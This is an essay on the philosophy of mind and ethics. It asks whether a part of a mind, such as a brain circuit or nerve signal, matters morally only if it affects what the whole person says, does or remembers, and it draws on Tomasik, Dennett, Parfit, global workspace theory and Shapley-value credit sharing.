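# Does a part of a mind matter morally only if it affects what the whole does?

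## What does it mean to say that a part matters only through the whole?

A human brain does much of its work in parts whose activity never shows in anything the person says, deliberately does or later remembers. Circuits keep the body upright, sort sounds and prepare movements that never happen, all without the person knowing. Ethicists usually ask whether a whole person or animal matters morally, and fewer have asked whether the parts do. One answer, which this report calls output-dependence, is that a part matters only if, or only as far as, it affects what the whole does.

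Suppose, for example, that a woman steps on a tack. Nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to actual or threatened tissue damage, send electrical signals to the spinal cord, which processes them and passes them to the brain along several routes at once, as van Strien and Hollmann (2025) describe in *Pain Perception and Modulation*. The review *Recent advances in nanomaterial-based strategies for chronic pain alleviation* explains that local anaesthetics block the sodium channels a nerve fibre needs to carry an impulse. If a doctor has injected one around the woman's ankle, the nociceptors in her sole can still fire, but their signals stop at the ankle. *The Ankle Block*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, describes injections at five sites, one for each nerve, to prepare a foot for surgery.

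The case comes from Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering on his website, Reducing Suffering. He places the drug between the wound and the brain, because a drug at the wound itself would stop the nociceptors from firing and leave no activity to evaluate. Suppose also that the block outlasts the injury, so the woman feels no pain later. She doesn't cry out or limp, and she has nothing to remember. Has anything bad happened?

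The hole in her foot is bad for her, and it may become infected. It is harder to say whether the firing of the nerve cells is also bad in itself. Most people would say no, because she felt no pain, and the medical definitions support that answer. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an unpleasant experience and adds that nobody can infer it from activity in sensory neurons alone. Van Strien and Hollmann call nociception, the signalling of damage, an input to the brain, and pain an output of it. But the IASP also warns that a human or an animal that cannot communicate may still be in pain, so silence is weak evidence that there is no pain. And defining pain as something a person feels doesn't settle whether a part of a person can feel.

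Tomasik breaks the ordinary, undrugged version of the story into 24 steps, from the victim's decision to buy a wall map to her swearing off tacks. At step 14 the assessment "damage" spreads through much of her brain, and at step 15 she realises that her foot hurts. On most theories of consciousness, the pain starts at one of those two steps. Someone who thinks speech is essential would place it at the "Ouch" in step 17, and an economist who infers people's wants from their purchases might look to the last two steps, where she stops buying tacks. An ankle block breaks the chain well before step 14, so it prevents the pain on any of these views.

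People can agree that the firing in the foot is harmless but disagree about why. A believer in output-dependence says it is because the signals never got through. Someone else may say that a few nerve cells in a foot cannot feel anything, whether or not their signals get through. We can't tell from the tack example alone which reason is right, and the two lead to very different conclusions about a large, busy circuit inside the brain.

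### Tomasik's statement of the view

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that some present-day software deserves a very small but non-zero degree of moral consideration. This software learns by reinforcement, which means that it adjusts its behaviour in response to numerical rewards and punishments. One objection is that human brains contain many subsystems at least as complex as these programs, and nobody perceives those subsystems as conscious. Tomasik replies that the subsystems may be conscious "to themselves". He argues that you don't perceive their consciousness for much the same reason that you don't perceive his: neither influences your speech, memory and deliberate action enough for you to report it.

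Tomasik then imagines an opponent who insists that only the "famous and powerful" parts of a brain matter, and that "the lower-level systems are morally irrelevant unless they affect the higher-level outputs". He rejects this, comparing it to ignoring poor and powerless people, or animals that cannot fight for their own interests. He names nobody who holds the view, and a view without a named defender is easy to misstate, so there is reason to spell it out carefully before judging it.

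### The terms

Cells make up tissues, tissues make up organs, organs make up animals, and people make up teams and governments. These are levels of organisation. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?* traces these levels from atoms to the biosphere and points out that a footballer is also part of a team. A component, or subsystem, is a part, such as a brain circuit or a software process, that does its own processing within a larger system. A higher-level output is what the whole system says, deliberately does or stores in explicit memory, which a person can call up and recount. Without the block, the woman's outputs would include crying out, pulling out the tack and telling the story the next day.

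Moral weight is how much a being's or a component's good and harm should count, for its own sake, in deciding what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is at least some reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A fingernail is as much a part of a person as a nerve is, but it has no moral status, and nobody needs to justify clipping one and throwing it away.

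Phenomenal consciousness is the usual candidate for what could make a component matter morally when a fingernail doesn't. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with felt pain. The subject of an experience is whoever or whatever has it. People normally assume that each brain has one subject, the one who talks. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules examine the hypothesis that there are more, each supported by some part of the brain and inaccessible to the subject who talks. Experiences can also have valence, meaning that they feel good or bad, though perhaps not all do. If hedonists are right that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse, a circuit that experienced only the edges of objects would be conscious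 but have no welfare.

Functionalism is also easy to confuse with output-dependence, because both views are about what things do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes a state a pain or a thought is the role it plays in the cognitive system it belongs to, and not what it is made of. This is a theory of what pain is, and it leaves open how large the system has to be, so someone can accept it and still either accept or reject output-dependence. A functionalist can hold that the right role inside a component is enough for pain there, even if the component doesn't affect what the person does. Tomasik, for example, calls himself a functionalist and rejects output-dependence. Fischer and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion from functionalism. They argue that a state must stand in the right relations to stimuli, behaviour and other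 mental states, and that few groups of neurons are likely to have states that do.

### Three claims about influence

People can mean quite different things when they say that the firing in the foot doesn't matter because it never reached the brain.

People who say this may mean that a component gets its moral weight from its influence on the whole. Suppose two feet have exactly the same nerve activity, but one has a block at the ankle. On this claim, the activity in the unblocked foot can have weight of its own, while the same activity in the blocked foot has none. This view, called output-dependence, makes a component's importance depend on facts outside it, which is unusual but not absurd. A completed ballot, for example, counts only once it is in the box.

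Or they may mean that a part's influence is our evidence that it has experiences. Scientists mostly learn which brain processes go with consciousness by comparing brain activity with what people report. Fischer and colleagues stress that little follows from such research about anything that cannot report, because it finds conditions that go along with people's reports of experience and does not explain what experience is. If a component had no influence on speech, the data would be the same whether or not it felt anything. On this claim, the two feet have equal moral weight, whatever that weight is, and differ only in what anyone can find out about them. Output-dependence assigns the blocked foot a weight of exactly zero, whereas someone who treats influence as evidence should be unsure. Even a low probability of experience counts for something in expectation, as Tomasik argues for his learning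 programs.

Another claim is that a part matters only as a means to the good of the whole. Van Strien and Hollmann note that nociception often works without awareness and sets off automatic changes of posture that protect the body. With her ankle numb, the woman may walk on the tack all afternoon. Her nerve signals would have been valuable to her in the way a smoke alarm is, as a warning and not as something whose welfare matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kant argued similarly that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people likelier to mistreat human beings. His argument gives animals some protection but no moral status. If parts of a mind matter only as means, the activity in neither foot has any moral weight of its own.

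Usefulness and output-dependence are easy to confuse because both give the blocked foot no moral weight, but they differ about the unblocked foot. Someone who says "nociceptors matter only because of the pain they cause her" is talking about her pain and her good. Output-dependence, taken strictly, is the odder claim that once a component has influence, its own good or harm begins to count in addition to hers.

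### All or nothing, or more and less

Output-dependence comes in two versions. Let *s* be the moral weight a component would have based only on how intense or rich its experience is, and let *e* be its effect on the higher-level outputs, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control. The all-or-nothing version gives the component a weight of *s* if *e* is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The proportional version gives it a weight of *e* × *s*.

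Suppose the block leaks and *e* is 0.01 (an invented figure), just enough for the woman to shift her weight without knowing why. The component then counts in full under the all-or-nothing version, but only a hundredth as much under the proportional version. If the block didn't leak, the component would count for nothing under either version.

The all-or-nothing and graded versions of this view mirror a debate over whether moral status has a threshold or rises by degrees. Thresholds can seem arbitrary. Most of the properties that people cite as grounds of moral status come in degrees, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) observes, so anyone who proposes a threshold has to justify where it falls as well as the property it uses. A defender of the all-or-nothing version can reasonably reply that the line between no effect and some effect is about the least arbitrary line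 there is. But on that version, one stray impulse can make a component's full moral weight count. Requiring "enough effect" avoids this problem, though its defenders then have to say how much is enough.

The proportional version has no such jump, but the ranking it produces is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if moral status rose with intelligence, more intelligent people would have a stronger right not to be killed. Similarly, if two components had equally bad experiences, the proportional version would give more moral weight to the one with more influence over speech.

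Anyone who rejects "no effect, no weight" holds that a component with no effect on the outputs could still have some weight. They don't have to produce an example, because they claim only that such a component is possible. This also means rejecting the proportional version, because *e* × *s* is zero when *e* is zero. Rejecting only the proportional version commits someone to less, because they can deny that weight rises in step with influence and still believe that a component with no influence has no weight.

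Some views give influence a large role but are not forms of output-dependence. Tomasik asks what would happen to the importance of the damage-signalling neurons if someone gradually removed their links to the higher brain. It might drop to zero, or it might shrink without ever reaching zero. Anyone who thinks it never reaches zero has given up output-dependence, however steeply the importance falls. Tomasik sketches a similar curve over the stages of the injury, with importance highest where the signal spreads through the brain and tapering off before and after. He accepts that anyone who adopts a curve that never reaches zero must care at least a tiny bit about nociception in the foot.

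None of this implies that every component matters. In the notation, *s* may be zero, because the component may have no experience, or only experience without valence. Fischer and colleagues put a very low probability on the claims that would imply brain parts are conscious. Tomasik invites readers to picture the nociceptors as voiceless creatures that would scream if someone wired them to the right machinery, but he concedes that the missing machinery may be what makes them matter. He also imagines a program that prints "Ouch, make it stop!" every second until a variable named pain_level falls below 5. Although the variable completely controls what the program prints, he thinks setting it to an enormous number would be morally trivial, because the program can do so little in response.

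So a person can reject output-dependence and still say that nothing bad happened in the numbed foot beyond the hole. Her reason then has to be that the nerve cells there are too few or do too little. That reason may not apply to a circuit of many millions of neurons in the brain, even if the circuit has just as little effect on what its owner says.

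## What counts as affecting the output?

The formula *e* × *s* treats a component's effect on the higher-level outputs as a number between 0 and 1, but does not specify how to measure it. "Effect" can mean several things, and a component can have an effect in one sense but not in another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a case from the philosopher David Lewis. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. Her partner sees her pull the trigger and doesn't shoot, though he would have if she hadn't. The dictator would have died even if she had not taken aim, but her doing so still helped cause his death. Her partner's taking aim caused nothing, though it easily could have.

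In a brain, a component has an *actual effect* if its signal is in the chain of causes that led to the output. It *makes a difference* if the output would have been different without it. It has a *capacity* to affect the output if it could change the output in other circumstances. The woman's aim had an actual effect but made no difference, and her partner's aim had only a capacity to have one.

Capacity is the broadest of these definitions, and probably too broad. The nociceptors in the numbed foot don't affect what their owner says, but they would if the drug wore off. So if capacity is enough, the numbed foot counts, even though it was supposed to be the clearest case of a component that doesn't. A defender of output-dependence could count only effects that would occur in circumstances close to the real ones. Lewis needed a similar limit in his later theory of causation, which considers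 only changes "not too distant" from what happened, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a theory needs some measure of distance. A drug wearing off seems close and growing a new nerve seems far, but it isn't obvious where to draw the line between them.

### When the strongest signal wins

Suppose a man at a picnic hears a wasp. One circuit in his brain pushes him to go on eating, with a strength of 9. Another pushes him to run, with a strength of 7, and another to scratch his knee, with a strength of 2. The strongest signal sets the action, so he goes on eating. (The numbers in this example and the calculations below are illustrations, not measurements.)

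Removing the running circuit or the scratching circuit would leave him still eating, but removing the eating circuit would make him run. So only the eating circuit makes a difference to what he does. The running circuit still has the capacity to make a difference, because it would win if its strength rose by more than 2. The scratching circuit would need a rise of more than 7.

Whether the running circuit has an actual effect depends on the wiring. If its signal dies out before the brain compares the three, it has none. If the signal arrives but the brain acts on a different one, the answer is less clear. Lewis imagined a major and a sergeant who shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who always obey the higher rank. The soldiers hear both men but advance because of the major. Similarly, a defender of the view would need to know whether the brain acted on a signal, not just whether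 the signal arrived. Neuroscience might one day provide that detail.

If the man had a duplicate of the eating circuit, also with a strength of 9, removing either copy would change nothing, because the other would still beat the running circuit. Neither copy would make a difference, and neither would the other two circuits. So if only difference-making counts, no circuit in the contest would have any moral weight, even though removing both copies would make him run. Adding a duplicate circuit could therefore leave a brain with no morally important parts. This is hard to accept, so simple difference-making fails as a definition of effect.

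Working networks also have this kind of redundancy. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) trained a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and then disabled its parts. Disabling one particular neuron alone barely changed the score. When they disabled neurons in many combinations and averaged the results, the same neuron ranked as the most influential. They also describe the Sprague effect, in which damage to one brain region disrupts a behaviour and later damage to another region partly or fully restores it. Whether a region makes a difference can therefore depend on which other regions are intact.

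Moral philosophers have argued for decades about people who, like the duplicate circuits, make no difference individually. The puzzle, as Tomlin (2022) describes it, is that a group seems to harm somebody although no single act seems to. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act alone changes nothing. According to Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, Parfit's argument rests mainly on intuitions about harms that have more causes than were necessary to produce them.

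A defender of output-dependence could use this idea and count any component that belongs to a group whose removal would change the output, provided that removing only part of the group would not. Without that condition, the scratching circuit would count, because removing it along with both eating circuits would also make the man run, even though it contributed nothing to his eating. With the condition, only the two eating circuits count, which solves the problem of duplicates for the all-or-nothing version.

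Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), he imagines two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. He concludes that neither man's act was worse for him, so, judged by results, they acted wrongly together but not individually. He thinks blame depends on what each man intended. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's earlier view and appeals to intentions. Parfit can leave open which man killed him, because he thinks the answer has no moral importance. Someone who believes in output-dependence has to settle such questions, because a component's moral weight depends on the answers.

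Parfit's case also doesn't quite fit here, because Parfit was asking what the gunmen did wrong, while the question here is whether part of a mind matters morally. Nobody thinks a gunman's own pain matters less because his bullet was redundant.

### When the signals add up

Some systems add signals together instead of selecting one. Tomasik uses the sum 3 + 1 − 4 + 2 = 2 to illustrate conflicting emotions that seem to cancel out before a person notices the result. Suppose each number is the signal from one circuit, and the total determines how warm or cold a letter a woman writes. All four circuits affect the letter, because removing any one signal would change the total. The −4 has the largest effect, even though it pushed against the result. Duplicate circuits would each make a difference too. A second circuit of strength 3 would raise the total to 5, and removing either copy would bring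 it back to 2.

But suppose the only question is whether she writes at all, and that she writes if the total is above 0.

| Signal removed | New total | Does she write? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −4 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No |

Now only the 3 and the 2 make a difference. The other two circuits have lost their moral weight, although the activity inside them is the same as before and only the rule for turning signals into an action has changed.

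Parfit describes the same contrast with a water cart. Many people can each pour a pint into the cart, which will carry water to wounded men in a desert. While the cart has room, every pint gives each man a little more to drink. Once it is full, an extra pint only makes a pint overflow, so nobody has a reason to add one. It makes sense that the reason to pour depends on whether the cart is full, since people pour to get water to the men. It is much harder to believe that how bad a pain is depends on whether the brain around it adds signals or picks the strongest.

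More precision won't remove this problem, because whether a component makes a difference depends on how the signals combine. Actual effect is less exposed to it, since all four signals went into the total in both versions of the letter. But the same signal of strength 1 would have no effect in a brain that discarded all but the strongest signal before acting. Someone who thinks that a pain is bad because of how it feels should therefore reject output-dependence. A defender of the view can consistently reply that a component's importance was always supposed to come partly from outside it.

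### Sharing the credit

The proportional version needs an actual number for *e*, and the test of belonging to a group gives only a yes or a no. One candidate is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Fakhar and Hilgetag, who used it for their averages, compare it to splitting an office energy bill according to how much each person used. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the calculation. Let the players arrive one at a time, note how much each adds to what the earlier arrivals could achieve, and average over every possible order:

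φ(*i*) = (1/*N*!) × the sum, over all *N*! orders, of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *N* is the number of players, *S* is the set of players who arrived before player *i*, and *v* is what a set of players achieves without the rest.

For the man at the picnic, let *v* be 1 if he goes on eating and 0 if he doesn't. The eating circuit that arrives first adds 1, and its duplicate adds nothing. Each copy comes before the other in half the orders, so each gets one half. The running and scratching circuits get nothing. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the same result for two identical AI models. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on Nuño Sempere's website, applies the method to the invention of calculus. If either Newton or Leibniz had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so neither made a difference, but each gets half the credit.

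This fixes the problem that the duplicates counted for nothing, but it has a serious drawback. The eating circuit had an *e* of 1 before the surgeon added the copy and has an *e* of one half afterwards. With ten copies, it would have an *e* of one tenth. If its experience were bad enough to give it an *s* of 6, its moral weight would fall from 6 to 3 when the copy was added, though nothing inside it had changed.

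A defender might answer that the two copies still add up to 6, and that perhaps the same experience shouldn't count twice just because it happens twice. Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a divided computer raises the same doubt. But the halving doesn't depend on the copy's experience. A surgeon could make a pain half as important by installing an electronic implant that did the same job as the copy and felt nothing.

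Copies also change the weight of other components. Suppose the man needs one circuit to spot the wasp and another to move his hand to swat it. Each circuit gets half the weight. If he gains a copy of the hand-moving circuit, the formulas in Kumar and colleagues raise the spotting circuit's share to two thirds and give each hand-moving circuit one sixth. They also discuss a variant that gives all the credit to the original signal when it causes its duplicate. The original would then keep its weight, but the copy would have none, however bad its experience.

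The shares also depend on how we divide the system into players. In *Shapley values*, a charity sends reminders that bring more people to a government's vaccination programme, and its share of the credit is 250,000 vaccinations. When the essay counts the government as ten separate bodies, all necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000. A brain has no official list of parts, so a circuit's moral weight could change if an anatomist redrew a boundary elsewhere in the brain.

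The choice of *v* also matters. If *v* in the original contest between 9, 7 and 2 is the strength of the winning signal instead of the action, the running circuit gets about 3.2 of the 9 points, although removing it changes nothing. *MinShap* (2026) explains that in statistics, a variable that adds no information once all the others are known can still add some to smaller groups of variables, and the average includes those groups.

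One could simply stipulate *v* and the list of players. The spare part is a different kind of problem, and it seems to rule out using shared credit to measure moral weight. The method was designed to divide up a result, and how bad an experience is for its subject isn't a share of any result.

### Which outputs, and how soon?

This report counts speech, deliberate action and explicit memory as higher-level outputs, which is close to Tomasik's list. The list leaves out reflexes, hormone release and habits that people learn without noticing. If reflexes counted, a spinal cord circuit that jerks a foot off a tack would count as affecting the output, even if the person knew nothing about it. Hormones are harder to classify because they can later affect outputs that are on the list. A circuit that raises a stress hormone doesn't directly produce speech, but it may lead a woman to snap at her husband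 an hour later.

Whether a pain affects the output can depend on which outputs count, as the sedative midazolam shows. Tomasik cites a survey of German doctors who used it during endoscopies, in which they pass a camera into the body. They reported that patients moaned with pain and sometimes screamed, and most described fierce defensive movements or having to hold patients down. Yet most patients remembered none of it, because midazolam blocks the formation of explicit memories, though the brain still learns normally from reward and punishment. If only explicit memory counted as output, the pain would have had no effect. If cries count, it had a large effect for a few minutes, and if learning counts, the effect may have lasted longer. Hardly anyone would say the pain didn't matter, so someone who thinks a part must affect the whole to matter can't require an effect on explicit memory, and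 has to accept an effect on any one of several outputs as enough.

The defender must also say how finely to describe an output. A duplicate eating circuit might make the man reach for his sandwich a few milliseconds sooner. If timing is part of the output, each copy affects the output, but so does almost everything else in his brain. Lewis saw the same problem with describing events too finely. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, and dying at a different time counts as a different death, then the victim's dinner is a cause of his death.

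Counting effects over long time spans has a similar result. A circuit that slightly speeds up the heart may disturb a person's sleep and so change what they say at breakfast. Over a few weeks, most circuits in a brain probably affect something the person says. If so, the all-or-nothing version would give full weight to nearly any circuit that has experiences, which is close to what its opponents wanted.

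These problems don't refute the view, but they do require it to be more precise. A defender could say that a component counts if, within a day, its signal actually helped to produce a cry, a remark, a deliberate act or a memory, described in no more detail than a bystander would use. This test would have vague edges and an arbitrary time limit, but so do many workable moral and legal rules. It is probably the best version of the view available, because it handles duplicates without counting every component.

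This version still has an odd consequence with any time limit above zero. Suppose a circuit in a man's brain is in distress at noon, and the distress would change something he says at six. He dies in his sleep at three, before the distress has affected any output. On this version, the distress at noon had no moral weight, but it would have had some if he had lived until the evening.

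## Why might influence be what makes a process matter?

It seems absurd that an implant could halve the importance of a pain, or that a man's death at three could cancel the badness of his distress at noon, but only if we assume the distress has a certain badness *s* before any other part of the brain responds to it. Several theories of consciousness hold instead that a signal becomes a feeling by having wide effects in the brain, so a signal without such effects has an *s* of zero. On these theories, there is no pain in the numbed foot for a believer in output-dependence to ignore.

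The argument's first premise is that a component's good or harm counts only if something feels it. Its second is that brain activity amounts to a feeling only if it influences enough of the rest of the brain. If both are true, a component without influence has no moral weight of its own. Many people who care about suffering would accept the first premise, so the argument depends mostly on the second.

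### Fame in the brain

Dennett (2001) argued in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* that the brain has no single place where the results of unconscious work arrive and the person becomes aware of them. When a woman steps on a tack, the result produced by the circuits that register the damage can become conscious where it is, by winning a competition for influence over other processes. Dennett compared this to fame. A person becomes famous when enough people know about them and act differently because of it, which doesn't require getting into a particular medium, such as television.

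Dennett himself pointed out a flaw in the comparison. Fame requires an audience of conscious people, and a theory that puts a conscious audience inside the head doesn't explain consciousness. So he preferred the term political influence, or "clout". Processes compete for control of the body, and the one with the most clout dominates until another displaces it. The competitors can be very simple, and each must be much less intelligent than the person they make up.

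He then told a story about Jim, who has written a remarkable first novel. On Tuesday, *Time* has Jim's picture ready for its cover, Oprah Winfrey has booked him and the bookshops have stacks of his book. On Wednesday an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody can think about anything else. Jim isn't famous, because although he has everything that normally leads to fame, the effects never come. Nor does he have a hidden quality that sets him apart from other unknown people. Fame consists of effects such as the crowds and the invitations, so it isn't a separate thing that causes them.

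Dennett thought the same was true of consciousness. On his view, for a signal to be conscious just is for it to affect memory, judgement and action in certain ways, so it doesn't become conscious first and have those effects as a result. Once we know what a signal did in the brain, there is no further fact about whether anyone felt it, just as there is no further fact about whether Jim was secretly famous.

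A case in Reducing Suffering shows how much this implies. A woman steps on a tack, but a loud boom behind her takes all her attention for a second. Does the pain still matter a little during that second? If the damage signal had none of its usual effects, Dennett would have to say that the signal was like Jim on the Wednesday and that she wasn't yet in pain.

Many people think this leaves out the feeling itself. Dennett replied with a story about naive Americans who accept that francs and yen are worth only what they can buy, but who think a dollar also has a value of its own. This extra value makes no difference to any purchase, so no economist could measure it, and the only reason to believe in it is the hunch. The argument is less persuasive for pain, because a person with a tack in her foot seems to know the hurt at least as directly as she knows its effects, while nobody perceives a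 dollar's inner value. Dennett would say that a theory must explain her conviction, but that the conviction need not be true. Readers who find that reply unbelievable will probably reject his whole account.

### From competition to broadcast

Dennett offered his metaphor as a way to understand global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later developed it. The man at the picnic can illustrate how the theory works.

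At any moment, many specialised networks in a person's brain are processing information in parallel, without the person being aware of it. One might process a buzzing sound, another the taste of a sandwich and another an itch in the knee. Tomasik's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) describes what happens next in LIDA, a computer model of global workspace theory. The networks form coalitions that compete to send their information to the rest of the system, and one coalition wins.

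If the buzzing wins, attention amplifies its signal, which reverberates between distant regions until much of the brain is active in a coordinated way. Neuroscientists call this sudden amplification "ignition", and according to the theory, it happens roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a sight or sound begins. The losing signals fade. The winning information becomes available to the processes that classify things, store memories, judge what is good or bad, and plan deliberate actions, which is called global broadcast. The man can now say "wasp", remember it later and decide whether to move. Because only one item is broadcast at a time, his experience seems to come in a sequence, although his brain is doing many things at once.

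Dehaene and Naccache proposed that this availability *is* what we experience as a conscious state. Dennett agreed, and complained that some scientists accept the mechanism but still expect broadcast to produce some further inner experience. Stan Franklin, one of the managers of the LIDA project, which built a workspace, held roughly this view. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, he considered an earlier version of his program "functionally conscious" but not phenomenally conscious, which suggests he doubted that broadcast is enough for feeling.

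Higher-order theories also make consciousness depend on more than the circuit that carries the signal. They hold that a state is conscious only if the system has a thought about it or represents it in some similar way. In Tomasik's tack story, the pain would begin when the woman realises that her foot hurts, not when the damage signal spreads. A single thought about the signal might be enough, even if most of the brain never received the signal.

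### Experience without access

The philosopher Ned Block thinks theories like Dennett's conflate two kinds of consciousness. Information is *access conscious* if it is ready for use in speech or action, and Block distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. If he is right, a component could have a feeling that the rest of the brain cannot use, and the person would never know.

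In a reply that Reducing Suffering summarises, Michael Cohen and Dennett objected that nobody could study such experiences scientifically. Even a neuroscientist who recorded every cell in an isolated circuit would expect the same readings whether or not the circuit felt pain.

It doesn't follow that the circuit feels nothing, because something can be true even if nobody can find it out. For example, an exact number of raindrops fell on London in the year 900, though nobody will ever know what it was. Cohen and Dennett's supporters could answer that someone could in principle have counted the drops, while no observer could ever detect an inaccessible experience. But if the circuit is a subject, then it observes its own experience, and we could rule that out only if we already knew that it feels nothing.

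People who think a process matters only if it has influence could also appeal to simplicity, since scientists have good reason not to believe in things that explain nothing. That rule is sound for explaining behaviour, but it works less well for deciding whether a being is suffering, because a harm can be real without helping to explain anything. Because hidden experience can't be studied, we have reason not to be confident that it exists, but little reason to be confident that it doesn't.

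So the argument needs the stronger claim that consciousness is the same thing as broadcast, or fame. Fischer and colleagues think claims like this about what experience is go well beyond the data, which show only what accompanies people's reports. They use this point against people who infer that components are conscious because components also broadcast signals, but it counts equally against anyone who infers that a component feels nothing because its signals aren't broadcast.

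### A signal in context

Influence might matter because a nerve signal is perhaps a pain only in a system that reacts to it as one. This argument doesn't rely on any particular theory of the brain. Up close, a pain signal is just some neurons making other neurons fire, and the same pattern elsewhere could signal warmth or help someone find a word. Similarly, a referee's whistle stops a football match only because the players treat it as a signal to stop.

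Reducing Suffering develops this idea through a man named Bob, who has stepped on a tack. He cries "I'm in pain!" and, when asked what pain is, points to his head. He must be pointing at more than the words, because a simple program can print them, and more than the chain of signals leading to the words, because a row of computers could pass a message along to a printer. A machine that pulled tacks out of its own feet wouldn't have everything Bob means either. We could add a rich network of concepts, with a node for "pain" that lights up at the right times, but we might as well call that node "Node #24819" unless it set off stress, avoidance and so on.

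This is a good reason to doubt that the nociceptors in a numbed foot are in pain, since almost nothing there reacts to their firing. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly explains why people dread being awake for surgery but don't mind it under anaesthesia. The parts of the brain that would make them recoil, plan an escape and form a traumatic memory never receive the signal.

The argument is much weaker against larger components, because the required reactions might all take place inside one. A circuit with its own way of evaluating damage, its own memory of it and its own efforts to make it stop would supply the context itself, even if none of this reached the rest of the brain. Context also seems to come in degrees. Reducing Suffering compares the reactions to brush strokes, none of which is a painting, although each adds something to the picture. On that view, a circuit with only a few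 of the reactions might have something slightly like pain.

Speech is one of the less important parts of a pain response. Reducing Suffering compares directly stimulating two different parts of a person's brain. Stimulating the network that registers damage would be about as bad as a real injury, even if the person hadn't stepped on a tack. Stimulating only the speech circuits, so that the person said "Ouch, my foot!", would hardly matter, because speech comes too late in the process.

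### Broadcast and output come apart

Output-dependence is about higher-level outputs, while workspace theory is about what happens in the brain before any of them. A signal can meet either condition without meeting the other.

An experiment that Dennett discusses shows how a signal can affect the output without being broadcast. Debner and Jacoby (1994) briefly showed people a word, such as "table", then asked them to complete the beginning of a word, such as "tab", without using the word they had just seen. People who had noticed "table" could follow the instruction and write "tablet" instead. But if it had appeared too briefly for them to notice, they became *more* likely to write "table". The unnoticed word changed a deliberate response, so under output-dependence the circuit that registered it counts. On workspace theory, the circuit's activity was unconscious, so there was no feeling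 to count.

A broadcast signal can also fail to affect any output. A man with a dull ache at a concert may not mention it or act on it, and may forget it by the interval, even though his brain broadcast it for an hour. Dehaene and Naccache note that the workspace holds far more than anyone can describe or store in long-term memory. Some patients who cannot speak or move may still have a working broadcast.

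These theories therefore support a *broadcast condition*, under which a component's activity matters only if its content reaches the rest of the brain. They support output-dependence only indirectly, because broadcast usually affects what people say and do. Someone who finds the theories convincing would do better to adopt the broadcast condition, which is also easier to defend. It gives full weight to the pain of patients on midazolam, even if they don't remember it. It needs no arbitrary one-day limit, because the relevant effects follow within about a second. It also counts the noon distress of the man who died at three, provided that distress was broadcast.

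Some strange cases remain, but they are much smaller. If he had died a tenth of a second before ignition, the broadcast condition would imply that the distress never happened. Dennett would have accepted this. He thought it was as incoherent to say that information was conscious for a few milliseconds without the normal aftermath as to say that someone was famous for a few minutes without any aftermath.

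### Why must the broadcast be global?

Even if broadcast is what turns a signal into a feeling, it isn't obvious why the signal must reach the whole brain. Tomasik points out that a "global" broadcast matters even though it usually stays inside one head and doesn't spread across the planet.

Fischer and colleagues report a similar argument from Michael St. Jules. A signal can spread to all the smaller parts of a component without going any further. If reaching every part of a brain makes a signal conscious, reaching every part of a component should do the same, unless whole brains are special. Fischer and colleagues add that the difference between the two may be only practical, not principled, because people can tell us about global broadcasts but not local ones. Reducing Suffering extends the argument to a single neuron, where some inputs promote firing, others inhibit it, and the outcome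 affects the cells downstream.

Ignition offers a possible answer. If workspace theory is right, a global broadcast differs from a local one in more than how far it travels. A signal with enough support feeds back on itself and grows until it dominates much of the brain, while one with slightly less support dies away. Dennett also thought the competition among signals had thresholds, and that these best explain why people distinguish so firmly between conscious and unconscious events.

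Tomasik doubts that consciousness involves anything like the change from a liquid to a gas, because brains vary continuously across the animal kingdom and he finds it hard to believe that two completely unconscious parents ever had a conscious child. That is a reasonable argument against a sharp line between species, but ignition would be a sharp line between events in a single brain. Brains can differ gradually in size and complexity even if each ignites suddenly.

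Ignition has a more serious weakness as a reply to St. Jules. It separates signals that sustain themselves from signals that fade, but some signals may sustain themselves locally. For example, a loop of neurons within one region might feed back on itself until it had recruited every neuron it could reach.

A defender has a stronger argument if they focus on what receives the signal. In a whole brain, the receivers include processes that evaluate, remember and plan. If a signal is a pain only because a system reacts to it as one, then broadcasting it to a million neurons that detect edges produces no pain, however suddenly they ignite. The same argument handles the case of planet Earth, because the reactions that make the signal a pain already take place in one head and the signal doesn't need to go any further.

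But the receivers can be very simple. Tomasik describes a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. It works out which reading is furthest from its usual level of reward, broadcasts that reading to the rest of its program, adjusts its behaviour and keeps a log that it can report from. The robot fits the rough outline of workspace theory. Tomasik thinks it is marginally sentient, but most people would deny that it feels anything. Anyone who denies this must say that the robot's receivers aren't rich enough, and specify how rich they would need to be. A component that met that standard would count, whether or not its signals ever left it.

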